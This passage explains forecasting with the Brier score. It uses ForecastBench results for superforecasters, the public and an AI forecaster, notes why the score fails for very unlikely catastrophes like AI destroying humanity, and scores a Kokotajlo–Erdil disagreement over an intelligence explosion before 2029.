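The last column shows why forecasters like this rule. Someone who believes the chance is 40 per cent can expect the best score by saying 40 per cent, so exaggerating in either direction worsens the score on average. The claim that AI "may" do most office work by about 2030 gets no score.

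A single result still proves very little. If an event has a 40 per cent chance of happening, someone who was certain it would happen will get a perfect score four times in ten. It takes many forecasts to tell judgement from luck, which is why Tetlock needed thousands. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports results from ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores forecasts of real events, where lower scores are better. The median forecast of a group of superforecasters averaged 0.111 and that of the general public 0.145. Answering 50 per cent every time would score 0.25. The AI system that the paper describes did about as well as the superforecasters.

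The Brier score works badly for very unlikely disasters. If AI does not destroy humanity, a forecaster who gave that outcome a 10 per cent chance scores 0.01 and one who gave it 1 per cent scores 0.0001, a difference so small that the score on any other question would outweigh it. Nobody would be alive to score the forecasts if the disaster did happen. Forecasters who disagree about such a risk can therefore be compared only on events that should come earlier.

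*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at more than 50. If Kokotajlo's figure is taken as 50, the Brier scores, where lower is better, will be 0.64 for Erdil and 0.25 for Kokotajlo if it happens, and 0.04 and 0.25 if it doesn't. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control a robot that folds laundry about as fast as a person.
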